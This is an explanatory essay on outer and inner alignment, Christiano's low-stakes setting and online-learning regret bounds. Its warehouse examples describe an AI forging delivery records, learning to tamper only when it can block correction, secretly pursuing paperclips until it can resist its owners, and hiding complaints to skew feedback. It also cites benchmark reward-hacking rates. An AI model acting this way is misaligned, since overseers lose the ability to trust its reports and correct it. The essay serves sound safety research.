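# Outer alignment as a warm-up problem: solving an easier, well-defined case before intent alignment

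## What are intent alignment, outer alignment and inner alignment?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Many researchers divide its central problem in two. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective, a rule for scoring a system's behaviour, that captures what people want well enough. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained system to pursue that objective and not some other goal. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano suggested that outer alignment is a good place to start, as practice for the whole problem. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center.

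### Intent alignment

Christiano calls the whole problem intent alignment. An AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its users or developers want it to do. He gave this definition in April 2018, when he still called the property "alignment", and was using "intent alignment" by March 2019, in the essay *What failure looks like*.

Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not its knowledge or skill. Christiano used the example, with Filan, of an AI that runs logistics for a warehouse. If the AI pays for faster trucks because it believes its operator cares most about speed, when the operator would rather have saved the money, it has made a mistake. It is still intent aligned, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An AI that hid late deliveries to make itself look good would be misaligned, even if it ran the trucks well.

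In the phrase "trying to do what people want", both "want" and "people" are vague. Christiano told Filan that he thinks of a system trying to "do what Paul wants", and acknowledged that this has "a broad range of interpretations". The warehouse operator may want this week's parcels out on time, a business that lasts, and whatever she would choose after a month's reflection, and these can conflict. She is also only one of the people affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a system as misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". A system whose routing plan pleases the operator but exhausts the drivers could therefore count as either aligned or misaligned.

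"Trying" is no clearer, because a neural network is a very large collection of numbers, and nothing guarantees that it contains separate beliefs and desires as people are supposed to have. When Filan raised this, Christiano agreed that the word is shorthand and defined it from the designer's standpoint. An output is optimized for an outcome if learning that the system chose that output makes the designer think it more likely to lead to that outcome. Suppose an engineer has two routing plans and cannot tell which would end with the operator losing control of the warehouse. If learning that the AI picked the first plan makes her think that plan is more likely to end that way, then from her standpoint the AI is optimizing for the loss of control. Someone who knows different things may judge otherwise, and Christiano accepted that in a sense both could be right.

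The definition of alignment is still vague. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that the literature holds many definitions, not all of them compatible. It adds that much current work uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. This definition is easier to test, but it leaves out what Christiano cared about, which is what the AI is trying to do. Behavior may not reveal that, because an honest dispatcher and one that is biding its time may act identically for weeks.

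Christiano accepts a loose definition of intent alignment because he is concerned with flagrant cases, where an AI works against people so plainly that it is misaligned under every reading of "what Paul wants". The looseness is inconvenient when a researcher has to decide whether a proposed method works.

### The two-step plan

Developers of a machine learning system choose an objective rather than writing out the system's behaviour line by line. A learning algorithm then looks for a network that scores well on that objective. The algorithm is usually some form of gradient descent, which changes the network's internal numbers in many small steps, each chosen to improve the score.

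The warehouse AI runs in a distant data centre. Records of how the deliveries went arrive there over the days or weeks after it makes its decisions, and these records are the only information about the warehouse used in training. Perhaps months later, someone marks a certain week as a good one and adds it to a dataset. The next round of training then makes the AI more inclined to act as it did that week.

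Christiano said he uses "outer" and "inner" mostly to describe one kind of two-step plan. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". Ideally, this objective would assess a system's whole behaviour and measure exactly how good deploying the system would be for people. The second step is to build a system that has adopted the objective, or at least doesn't optimize for anything else.

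Christiano acknowledged that the meaning of "objective" shifts slightly between the two steps. In step one, the objective is an external ranking of possible systems or behaviours. In step two, the developers hope that the system has some internal counterpart of that ranking and uses it to choose its own actions. The training procedure does not guarantee that it will.

### A bad objective

Suppose the developers score the AI by the average delivery time in the records. They want parcels to arrive soon, but the score doesn't measure this accurately when a late parcel is recorded as on time. An AI that alters records can therefore score as well as, or better than, one that finds better routes, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Christiano said that, in the extreme case, such a system has a motive to seize all of the data flowing back to the data centre.

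This is reward hacking, which is scoring well on the objective in ways its designers did not intend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, describes it as improving a measured objective by exploiting "omissions or artifacts" in it. Forging records is the crudest way, but the warehouse AI could also shorten the average without falsifying anything, by turning down orders from remote addresses. *Singapore Consensus 2026* gives the example of ordinary chatbots, which can learn to pander to users' opinions when they are trained to say things users approve of.

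Current systems do this, though how often depends heavily on the test. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models reviewed every trial, and each finding was confirmed by hand. Across fourteen models, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) contained an attempt to get the score without doing the intended work. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that on hard programming problems, nearly every model tested tried to recover the answer instead of deriving it, in an environment where the answer could not leak. The attempts clustered on the hardest problems, which may explain part of the gap between the two findings. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such rates, but cites one comparison in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a variant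 trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward). This suggests that training on a score can make a model tend to chase the score, but the evidence comes from one model family and one benchmark.

The natural remedy is to catch the cheating and train against it. In Christiano's warehouse example, the AI replaces the delivery figures once, people notice and repair the damage, and the dataset then includes a case in which tampering counts as very bad. The AI could learn at least two lessons from that case. One is to leave the records alone and concentrate on logistics. The other is to tamper only when it can stop the correction from reaching the data centre. The developers have penalised the tampering, but they still don't know which lesson the AI learned. If it learned the second, it would appear to behave well until it could block the correction permanently. Researchers disagree about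 whether to attribute such a failure to the objective or to the learner.

### A good objective and a different goal

Suppose the developers had a much better objective, based on when parcels really arrive, what the deliveries cost and how the staff fare. Forged records could not affect it. Training would still select only for good scores in the situations it covers, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour in those situations.

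*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates this with a maze. An agent earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training cannot favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently navigate to the red objects instead. Similarly, if every good week in a warehouse AI's training also ended with empty shelves, the AI may have learned to empty the shelves, and it would then ship goods that nobody ordered in a slack month.

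Distributional shift, a change between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later, exposes the difference. For the warehouse, that might be a port strike, the first holiday season or a new line of products. Christiano described it to Filan as a change in probabilities that makes events that were very rare in training common. He added that a rare event can cause trouble even without a shift, because a system that makes enough decisions will eventually encounter one. After a shift, the AI may simply lack the skill it needs, such as the ability to route around a closed port. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the case where the AI's skill carries over to the new situation but its goal does not.

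In Christiano's own, more extreme example of a wrong goal, the network running the warehouse ends up with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to do the logistics well, because good scores lead the developers to train more networks like it, which would share its goal. The developers therefore couldn't detect the problem from its scores. If it could later defend the data centre against its owners, it would no longer have a reason to do the logistics well. Christiano called this possibility "radically more speculative" than the story about tampering, and also more brutally catastrophic.

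The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" come from the 2019 paper, whose definitions are narrower than most of those above. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. If a trained network is an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, after the Greek for "below", because it sits one level beneath the learning algorithm that produced it. Training selects networks by the base objective, and a mesa-optimizer selects its outputs by its own mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the task of closing the gap between these two objectives. Outer alignment is the task of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. A network that does no internal search has no mesa-objective and therefore no inner alignment problem under this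 definition, although it can still behave badly after a distributional shift. Christiano's second step is broader, because it requires that no trained system optimize for anything other than its training objective.

Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. This is stricter than requiring the objective to capture what people want reasonably well, because a model must not have bad aims however skilled it becomes at raising the score. Recorded delivery time fails this test. Hubinger also pointed out that outer and inner alignment together yield only intent alignment. A dispatcher that aims at prompt delivery can still send its trucks into a flood if floods were missing from its training and it handles them badly.

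### Outer alignment as a warm-up

Christiano pictures several alternative routes to intent alignment, each with its own list of things that have to go right, and the labels "outer" and "inner" apply to only some of them. He told Filan that he does not expect the eventual solution to consist of one piece for outer alignment and another for inner alignment. But he thinks the problems that clearly must be solved for outer alignment are more likely to be "useful stepping stones, or warm up problems". In the warehouse example, a researcher following this strategy would set the paperclips aside for now and look for a scoring method under which an AI could not score well by tampering.

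Christiano at first likened outer alignment to an easy special case, then corrected himself, saying, "It's not technically a special case." A special case is the same problem restricted to some situations, so any full solution also solves it. For example, running a warehouse that ships only books is a special case of running one that ships everything. Outer alignment is instead a component of one particular plan for achieving intent alignment. Someone might produce an intent-aligned dispatcher without ever writing down an objective that captures what the operator wants, which would leave the outer alignment problem unsolved. So a researcher who gets stuck on outer alignment cannot conclude that intent alignment is out of reach.

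The other difficulty is that "find a good objective" is, as Christiano put it in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), "pretty vague". So when he wants a precise problem to work on, he studies the low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can't do much harm. This setting is a true special case of intent alignment.

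## Why work on an easier problem first?

When Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting in 2021, he gave three reasons for starting with one part of alignment instead of all of it. He argued that the subproblem is no harder than the original, that solving it would be real progress, and that a researcher who gets stuck on it would probably have gotten stuck anyway and is at least stuck on something easier.

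He also had a more practical reason for starting with an easier problem. Any early idea about alignment leaves part of the problem unsolved, so a researcher who wants a complete answer immediately will discard every idea she has. A smaller problem gives her a reason to keep a partial idea long enough to learn from it.

That practical reason applies to almost any smaller problem. The three premises are harder to satisfy, and whether they hold depends on how the smaller problem relates to the larger one.

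### Special cases, relaxations and components

A special case can't be harder than the full problem, because it covers only some of the same situations. For example, if no method can run a warehouse that ships only books, no method can run one that ships all kinds of goods, including books.

A relaxation keeps all the situations but weakens or drops a requirement. For example, the routing software might be allowed a month to compute each day's routes. A method that meets the real deadline also meets this one, so a relaxation can't be harder than the original either. But a solution to the relaxed problem may work only because the requirement is missing. If a planner assumes she has unlimited trucks, the fastest plan is to send one out with every parcel, and she learns nothing about routing. The mathematician George Polya warned in *How to solve it* (1945) that replacing a condition with a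 wider one lets in "improper, adventitious solutions" that have nothing to do with the original problem.

A component is part of one particular plan, so failing to solve it counts against only that plan. For example, a warehouse manager might plan to forecast next month's orders and stock the shelves to match. If she can't forecast demand, she may still be able to run the warehouse well by keeping larger reserves, or by buying goods only after customers have paid for them. Forecasting demand may even be harder than running the warehouse, in which case the first premise fails along with the third.

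Outer alignment, in the loose sense of finding a good objective, is also a component, so the third premise can fail for it. A researcher learns more from a failure when many plans share the component that failed. Christiano told Filan that interpretability, the attempt to understand what a network has learned by examining its internal workings, is part of many plans. A researcher stuck on a component like that has reason to doubt several plans, though not all of them.

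The low-stakes setting avoids this difficulty because it is a true special case. The second premise could still be false, since solving a special case may not help with the rest of the problem. Computer science has examples where it helped and examples where it did not.

### An easy case that carried over

Two haulage companies want to know which pays its drivers more, but neither will show the other its wages. They could both show their wages to a trusted accountant, who would announce only the answer. Secure computation is the branch of cryptography that replaces the accountant with a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages without revealing anything but the answer.

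In the easier version, both companies follow the protocol, but either may study the messages afterwards for clues to the other's wages. Cryptographers call such participants semi-honest. In the harder version, a company may send any message it likes.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson solved the harder version in 1987 in two stages, which *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round Secure Two-Party Computation* summarises. They first built protocols for semi-honest participants, and then a "compiler" that converts any such protocol into one that is secure against cheaters. Both stages assume that certain mathematical functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key.

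Heath (2025) explains how the conversion works in the lecture notes *Malicious Security and the GMW Compiler*. Whenever a company sends a message, it also proves that it computed the message as the rules require. An ordinary proof would reveal the wages, since the message depends on them, so the company uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. If a proof fails, the recipient stops.

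The proofs have to refer to a wage figure that the recipient can't see. So each company first commits to its figure, which is like sealing it in an envelope that the other company can't open and whose contents the sender can't change. Every later proof is about that committed figure.

Protocols also use random numbers, and a cheat could choose convenient ones. To prevent this, the companies toss coins together:

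- The first company picks 0 or 1 at random and seals it in an envelope.
- The second company picks 0 or 1 at random and announces it.
- The first company opens the envelope. The result is 0 if the two numbers match and 1 if they differ.

Each company chose its number before it knew the other's, so neither could steer the result.

These devices leave a cheating party little choice except to follow the rules or get caught. Because the compiler accepts any semi-honest protocol, cryptographers could apply what they had learned about the easy case to the hard one. In his monograph *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Goldreich later titled his account of this stage "Forcing Semi-Honest Behavior".

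The conversion can be very slow, because a company may have to prove facts about its own encryption. Heath values it mainly as evidence that efficient protocols might exist. The guarantee is also weaker, because a company that cheats can learn the answer and then quit before the other company receives it.

The compiler works because the rules of a protocol are precise, so a company can prove it followed them. Extending a low-stakes solution to high-stakes decisions would require something similarly definite to check an AI against. Christiano thinks work on objectives could supply part of it. He expects a good objective to resemble the specification developers would need for adversarial training, which means searching for situations where a system misbehaves and training it on them. He also expects that finding a good objective will require something like knowing what the model knows, which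 would help with a system that recognises its plan as harmful and conceals it. These are expectations about parts of a solution, and nobody has an equivalent of the compiler.

### An easy case that did not carry over

Suppose a warehouse manager is drawing up Monday's rota from a list of rules, such as "Ana or Ben works", and wants to know whether any rota satisfies every rule. This is an example of the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Each rule offers two options in 2-SAT and three in 3-SAT. 2-SAT is a special case of 3-SAT, because she can turn a two-option rule into a three-option rule by repeating one of the options.

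2-SAT is easy because each rule has only two options, so if one fails, the other must hold. If Ana is off, Ben must work. If the next rule is "Ben is off or Carla works", then Carla must work too. The rota is impossible only if, for some employee, one chain of rules leads from having the day off to working, and another leads from working to having the day off. The time needed to check this grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

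When a rule has three options, ruling one out no longer settles which of the others must hold. If the rule is "Ana, Ben or Carla works" and Ana is off, then Ben or Carla must work, but the rule doesn't determine which. The computer has to try one and go back to the other if that fails, and each rule like this can double the number of possibilities. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp showed that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although nobody has proved it.

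The first and third premises of Christiano's argument are true of 2-SAT. It is no harder than 3-SAT, and anyone who could not solve it quickly could not solve 3-SAT quickly either. The second premise does not hold. A fast method for 2-SAT is useful for rotas that have only two-option rules, but it brings the manager no closer to a fast method for other rotas. The method relies on each failed option forcing the next step, which is not the case in 3-SAT.

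A researcher who has solved only the easy case may not know whether her solution can be extended to the hard one, as semi-honest protocols can be extended to handle malicious parties, or whether it can't, as 2-SAT algorithms can't be extended to 3-SAT. She can at least ask whether it depends on something the hard case lacks. In the low-stakes setting, the obvious candidate is the time people have to correct a system after it makes a mistake.

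### A relaxation in alignment research

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who later argued against dividing alignment into outer and inner parts, recommends relaxing problems as a general habit. In *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020), he advises researchers to drop constraints until they can make some headway on the problem but still find it a little confusing.

His main example comes from his own work in 2018. He wanted to penalise an AI for its side effects, such as broken vases, and had convinced himself there was no clean way to do it. An AI penalised for every broken vase will try to stop people from breaking vases. If it is penalised only for breakages that are its own fault, it has an incentive to blackmail people into breaking vases in ways that technically don't count.

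After an hour at a whiteboard, Turner began to assume he had things he didn't. Assuming unlimited computing power didn't help. He then added a perfect model of the world, and finally a complete mathematical description of what people value. With that description, he wrote, the answer was "almost trivially obvious": an AI does harm when it reduces how well those values can still be achieved.

Nobody has such a description, so he then had to do without it. He instead penalised the AI for changing its ability to achieve any of a range of goals, whether or not people held them. This became a method called attainable utility preservation.

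A complete description of human values would solve much of outer alignment by itself, so Turner could not have assumed one in a finished method. Assuming one at first helped him work out what he meant by harm, and he could then look for a substitute for the description.

The story is weak evidence that relaxation works in general, because Turner picked one of his own successes and readers don't learn how many relaxed problems failed to help him. He admitted that he had tidied up his reasoning and that it took him weeks to understand why the equation seemed to work. By 2020 he knew of loopholes in it, though he did not think they were obvious. He also said that relaxation works badly on ill-posed problems, such as free will. He added that a researcher should keep some of the difficulty in the relaxed problem, which raises the question of which assumptions are fair.

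### When the harder problem is easier

Polya's "inventor's paradox" seems to count against starting with an easier problem. He wrote that "the more ambitious plan may have more chances of success."

In one of his examples, the task is to find a plane that passes through a given line and cuts a regular octahedron (two square pyramids joined at their bases) into two equal volumes. A student who thinks about the eight faces and their angles may struggle. The same problem for any solid with a centre of symmetry is easier, because it leaves out the faces, which don't matter. Any plane through the centre cuts such a solid in half, so the answer is the plane that contains both the line and the centre.

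In another example, a mathematician notices that the first four cubes add up to a square number (1 + 8 + 27 + 64 = 100) and might try to prove that the first *n* cubes always do. She would usually use induction, which means showing that if the claim is true for one value of *n*, it is also true for the next. But the claim is too vague for this. If she knows only that the first two cubes add up to some square, the total could be 16 as far as she knows, and adding the next cube, 27, would give 43, which is not a square.

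Polya's remedy was to prove something stronger:

1³ + 2³ + … + *n*³ = (1 + 2 + … + *n*)²

This formula gives the exact square that the total equals. For *n* = 2, the total is 3², or 9. Adding the next cube, 27, gives 36, or 6², which matches the formula. The same step works for every *n* because the difference between consecutive squares in the series is always the next cube. The stronger claim is therefore much easier to prove than the weaker one.

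The paradox exposes a gap in Christiano's third premise. A solution to the general problem also solves the special case, but it doesn't follow that someone stuck on the special case would also have been stuck on the general problem. The special case may be full of distracting detail, as the octahedron is, and a broader question might be easier. Christiano's word "probably" allows for this, but the inference can fail even when the easier problem is a true special case.

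However, Polya said that the ambitious plan needs "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present". In the example of the cubes, he got that vision from easy cases. He worked out the totals for *n* from 1 to 5, saw that they were the squares of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and noticed that these numbers rise by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5. He had the stronger formula to prove only after he saw this pattern. *Inventor's Paradox*, on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, says that this happens often and calls it the "Inventor's Paradise".

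Polya recommended trying either a more ambitious or a less ambitious problem. He wrote that a less ambitious problem can be a stepping stone if the solver is lucky and finds the extra remark that leads back to the original. If she never solves the less ambitious problem, the time she took from the original may be lost. He knew of no infallible way to choose which problem to try.

### Problems first or concepts first

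Alignment researchers have a similar disagreement. Filan described to Christiano a view he associated mainly with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. On this view, people don't yet understand the basics of AI well enough, so researchers should first work out what it means to be an agent and how an agent should make decisions. Alignment may then become easier.

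One argument for solving the easier problem first comes from chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation of the game. No real machine could do that, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match 47 years later. According to a passage in Turner's essay, anyone who can't state even the unlimited program is "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work". The passage gives the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who could not have made progress on a chess program before he had the idea of a search tree. By the same reasoning, if nobody can say what an aligned agent would compute given unlimited resources, work on the limited version may be premature.

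Shannon's machine also solves an easier problem, a relaxation that drops the requirement that the program finish in a reasonable time. Turner wrote that MIRI does a lot of this kind of relaxation. Christiano is reluctant to drop such requirements. He told Filan that he wants an aligned AI to be as effective as any other AI, because otherwise people will have a reason to use the others.

Christiano agreed that researchers may eventually need a better theory of optimization, or of bounded rationality, which is reasoning well with limited time and computing power. He would rather keep working on alignment until the lack of a theory stops him, because he will then know what the theory has to do. Bounded rationality probably has no single complete theory. Researchers could ask many questions about it and learn something from each answer without ever saying what they were looking for.

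In practice, he said, he takes something that an ordinary AI might learn, asks how an aligned AI could learn something equally useful, and tries to write down the algorithm. He may find that he needs, for example, a test of whether one thing has been optimized over another. He then reads what other people know about optimization and goes back to the algorithm, rather than starting a separate investigation of the topic. Curiosity about a concept can still influence which problem he picks.

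Christiano prefers this order because he thinks starting from problems has generally worked well in theoretical computer science and machine learning, but he did not claim that it is always the right order. He guessed that starting from problems might work less well in sciences that begin by observing nature, and said he doesn't know much about the history of science. He also allowed that the disagreement might come down to different beliefs about AI.

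A second example in Turner's essay falls between the two positions, because he started with a question about a basic concept and studied it through a special case. In 2019 he asked why instrumental convergence happens, meaning why agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as money or other resources. He could not answer this in general, so he proved whatever he could about artificial environments with a handful of states and no randomness. Half a year later he could explain "a great deal (but not everything)".

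Christiano wants the easier problem to come with a test for whether it has been solved, and he wrote one for the low-stakes setting. Turner, by contrast, did not need to know in advance what a solution would look like.

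## What is the low-stakes problem, and why would a good objective solve it?

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. Only its average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period must be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the AI.

A warehouse AI that only plans van routes is close to a low-stakes case. A bad route wastes an hour, and even a bad week loses the business only a few customers. If the same AI also controlled the ammonia in the refrigeration plant, one decision could kill everyone in the building, however good its decisions were on average.

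Christiano's definition also requires that all the AI systems in the world together can't quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. If they try, people must have time to collect data on the attempt and train the systems out of it before the damage becomes irreversible. This is an assumption about the world the systems act in, and the systems may have any goals.

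### Why only the objective is left

When stakes are low, developers can tolerate a distributional shift such as a port strike. The AI mishandles the first days of the strike, those days enter the training data with low scores, and the next round of training changes its behavior. Christiano's main claim is that the mistakes made while the AI adjusts do little harm in total. Developers can therefore train on the decisions that come up, without having to foresee the difficult ones.

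The same reasoning covers the network that secretly wants paperclips, and the developers don't need to find out what it wants. It does no harm while it runs the warehouse well. If it starts diverting steel, an accurate objective gives those decisions low scores, and training changes its behaviour before it can divert much.

All of this depends on the scores being accurate. If the objective gives a diverted shipment a high score because the records show a sale, more training reinforces the diversion.

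### The formal definition

An AI receives a sequence of T inputs and gives an output for each one. In the warehouse, the input at step t might be the morning's orders, and the output yₜ might be a delivery plan. Christiano defines three quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step. Utility is a single number for how well everything turns out.
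- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a limit on how much one output can matter. For any two outputs at the same step, U differs by at most ρ.
- k is the latency. Developers have time to train the AI on everything up to step t before it makes its decision at step t + k. If k is 1, each decision can benefit from the result of the one before it.

U includes long-run effects. If a plan saves an hour today but drives away a customer for years, the lost business lowers U today. The condition that the AI is aligned afterwards separates the harm done by one output from the harm done by later outputs.

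Regret is the utility an aligned AI of similar ability would have achieved over the whole run, minus the utility the actual AI achieved. A method solves the low-stakes problem if it keeps regret within O(ρk√T), which means at most some fixed multiple of ρ × k × √T. Because of the square root, making four times as many decisions only doubles the permitted regret, so the permitted regret per decision shrinks as the run gets longer.

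ρ does not capture the harm an AI can do by corrupting later training. For example, the AI might forge a delivery record that will mislead the next round of training. U is defined as if the later decisions were aligned whatever the record contains, so the forgery may appear to do almost no harm. Christiano's argument excludes this harm separately, by assuming that the developers have a perfect objective.

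### Adding up the decisions

With a perfect objective, the developers could compute Uₜ(y) exactly. Christiano argues that they could then meet the goal simply by training the AI on its own decisions as it makes them. He works through the case where k is 1.

Suppose the warehouse AI makes three decisions. If an aligned AI made all of them, the result would be worth 100. If the actual AI made the first and an aligned AI made the rest, it would be worth 97. If the actual AI made the first two, it would be worth 96, and if it made all three, 91. The actual AI's regret is therefore 9, of which its first decision accounts for 3, its second for 1 and its third for 5.

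To write this in general, let aₜ be the output that the aligned AI would give at step t. The loss from the actual decision is then Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). The losses add up neatly because

Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ)

Both sides describe the same history, in which the actual AI decides up to step t and an aligned AI decides from step t + 1 onwards. (They are equal on average, since nobody knows at step t what the next input will be.) For three decisions, the total loss is

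(U₁(a₁) − U₁(y₁)) + (U₂(a₂) − U₂(y₂)) + (U₃(a₃) − U₃(y₃))

Here U₂(a₂) cancels U₁(y₁), and U₃(a₃) cancels U₂(y₂), which leaves U₁(a₁) − U₃(y₃), or 100 − 91. This is a telescoping sum, and the terms cancel the same way for any number of decisions.

Christiano's version contains two slips that don't affect the argument. He defines regret as the actual utility minus the aligned utility, which would make a loss negative, but then equates it with a sum of aligned minus actual. He also numbers the utilities from step 0, although his inputs start at step 1.

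The cancellation matters because decisions change what happens later. If the AI sends every van north on Monday, it faces a different situation on Tuesday. Theorems about online learning usually compare a learner with an alternative only on the situations that actually arose, even though the alternative would have led to different ones. U already counts the later consequences of each output, so the sum of the losses is the true difference between the two histories.

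### What online learning adds

The remaining step is to show that the total loss is small. Online learning is training that continues during use. The learner makes a decision, observes the resulting loss, adjusts, and decides again. This doesn't require assuming that future data will resemble past data.

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, analysed a simple learner of this kind, which takes one step of gradient descent on the latest cost function after each decision. He meant it for problems such as farm and factory production, where the producer learns what the goods are worth only after making them.

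Zinkevich assumed that the costs are convex. A convex cost is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill never leads into a separate, shallower dip. Let D be the greatest distance between any two settings the learner may choose, G the steepest slope it can meet, and η (eta) the size of its steps. Compare the learner with the best fixed setting, which someone could pick out only with hindsight. A standard proof tracks the squared distance between the two:

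- After each decision, this squared distance falls by at least 2η times the learner's excess cost, minus an allowance of η²G² for overshooting.
- It starts at no more than D² and can't fall below zero, so over T decisions, 2η × regret ≤ D² + η²G²T.
- If η is D/(G√T), this gives regret ≤ DG√T.

Each high-loss mistake moves the learner closer to the best setting, so it can't make many of them. Halving every loss halves G, which is why the bound depends on ρ. For k = 1, regret is at most a fixed multiple of ρ√T.

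No learner can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than √T for convex costs in general. Suppose the AI must guess a fair coin toss each day. It can only be right half the time on average, but after T tosses one side will typically have come up around √T more times than the other. In hindsight, guessing that side every day would have done better on average.

Zinkevich's learner sees the whole cost function after each step, including what every other decision would have cost. In a real warehouse, only the cost of the plan that was carried out can be observed. *Online Convex Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2005) studies a learner with this narrower information and proves a bound that grows as T to the power of 3/4. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants, that is about 31,600 times ρ, compared with 1,000 times ρ for Zinkevich's. Christiano's perfect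 objective would remove this disadvantage, because developers could use it to score plans that nobody tried.

### How much can go wrong before retraining?

Suppose the AI makes T = 1,000,000 decisions, and each can lose at most a fraction ρ = 1/1,000,000 of the total value at stake. Even without any learning, the AI can't lose more than ρT, which is all of that value, so a useful bound has to be lower.

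Ignoring constants, Christiano's bound of ρk√T limits the loss to 10% of the total if k is 100. If k is 10,000, the bound is ten times the total, so it doesn't limit the loss. The bound improves on ρT only when k is less than √T, which is 1,000 here.

He describes the bound as meaningful when ρk, the damage AI systems can do before retraining, is small relative to the value at stake. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. When k is 10,000, ρk is only 1% of the total, but the bound still provides no guarantee.

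Research on delayed feedback gives a better bound. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that Weinberger and Ordentlich introduced in 2002, and extends it to varying delays. For a latency of k, the developers run k separate learners that take turns. If k is 100, the first learner makes decisions 1, 101, 201 and so on. By its next turn, the result of its last decision is available, so it faces no delay in feedback. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has regret of about ρ√(T/k), so the total regret across all k learners is about ρ√(kT).

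With this bound, the loss is at most 1% when k is 100 and 10% when k is 10,000. According to *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019), no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

Joulani and colleagues also found that delay does much less damage when each situation is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Old data is then as informative as new data, so the delay hurts mainly at the start, while the learner waits for its first feedback. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives a regret bound for this case of order √T plus the delay.

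| Latency k | Christiano's bound, ρk√T | Worst case with delayed feedback, ρ√(kT) | Fixed distribution, ρ(√T + k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1,000% | 10% | 1.1% |

The last column assumes a fixed distribution, so it is little help to Christiano, who introduced the low-stakes setting to allow situations to change during use. The middle column is the relevant one, and it makes his case stronger than he claimed.

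If the value at stake is ρT, as in this example, the possible loss is a fraction √(k/T) of it, where k/T is the share of the run that passes before feedback arrives. A warehouse that operates for ten years and waits two weeks for its data could lose about 6%. If it waited one day, it could lose about 1.7%.

Running 10,000 separate neural networks, each learning from one decision in 10,000, would be very wasteful, but Joulani and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Langford and others in which a single learner achieves the best rate by taking smaller steps. A harder problem is that their worst-case guarantee assumes that the delays don't depend on the learner's decisions. An AI that could hold back complaints about its worst deliveries would violate this assumption, because it would partly control the delays.

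The bounds are also sensitive to ρ. If one decision could lose a ten-thousandth of the total, the middle column would reach 100% at a latency of 100. Few people would call a single loss of that size a catastrophe, yet the bound would guarantee nothing. Christiano points out that the loss becomes relatively small if the AI runs for long enough. This is true if the value at stake keeps growing with the number of decisions, but it doesn't help when an early decision can destroy something irreplaceable.

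Developers can reduce both ρ and k by how they deploy a system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from Christiano's definition and outlines how an AI company might argue that a research assistant is safe. In the hypothetical plan, the assistant works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. While the assistant is in use, they score every answer and action and retrain it every k steps.

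They think it plausible that this setting is low-stakes. The system can affect the world only through what it does inside the data centre or sends out of it, and the resets limit how many of its actions it can coordinate. They also assume that the system isn't extremely superhuman. They assume that every error does as much harm as an adversary could, rather than relying on mistakes being random.

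### What the argument leaves open

Christiano acknowledges that the proof doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss functions are not convex. They have many local minima, and gradient descent can settle in one where the loss is far above the global minimum.

He replies that if training can't find the best network, this limits aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He also argues that any satisfactory alignment method must come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He thinks something like the √T bound should hold given such an explanation. He wrote in 2021 that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this view, and that he would change his mind if new ones were not.

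The first reply works only for obstacles that affect both kinds of system equally. Suppose gradient descent easily finds networks that plan good routes but rarely finds one that also reports its own mistakes. The AI could then have low regret against the best model that training can find but high regret against an aligned one. Christiano's second reply makes this difficulty part of the problem by requiring that a good objective be accurate and that developers be able to show it is easy enough to optimise.

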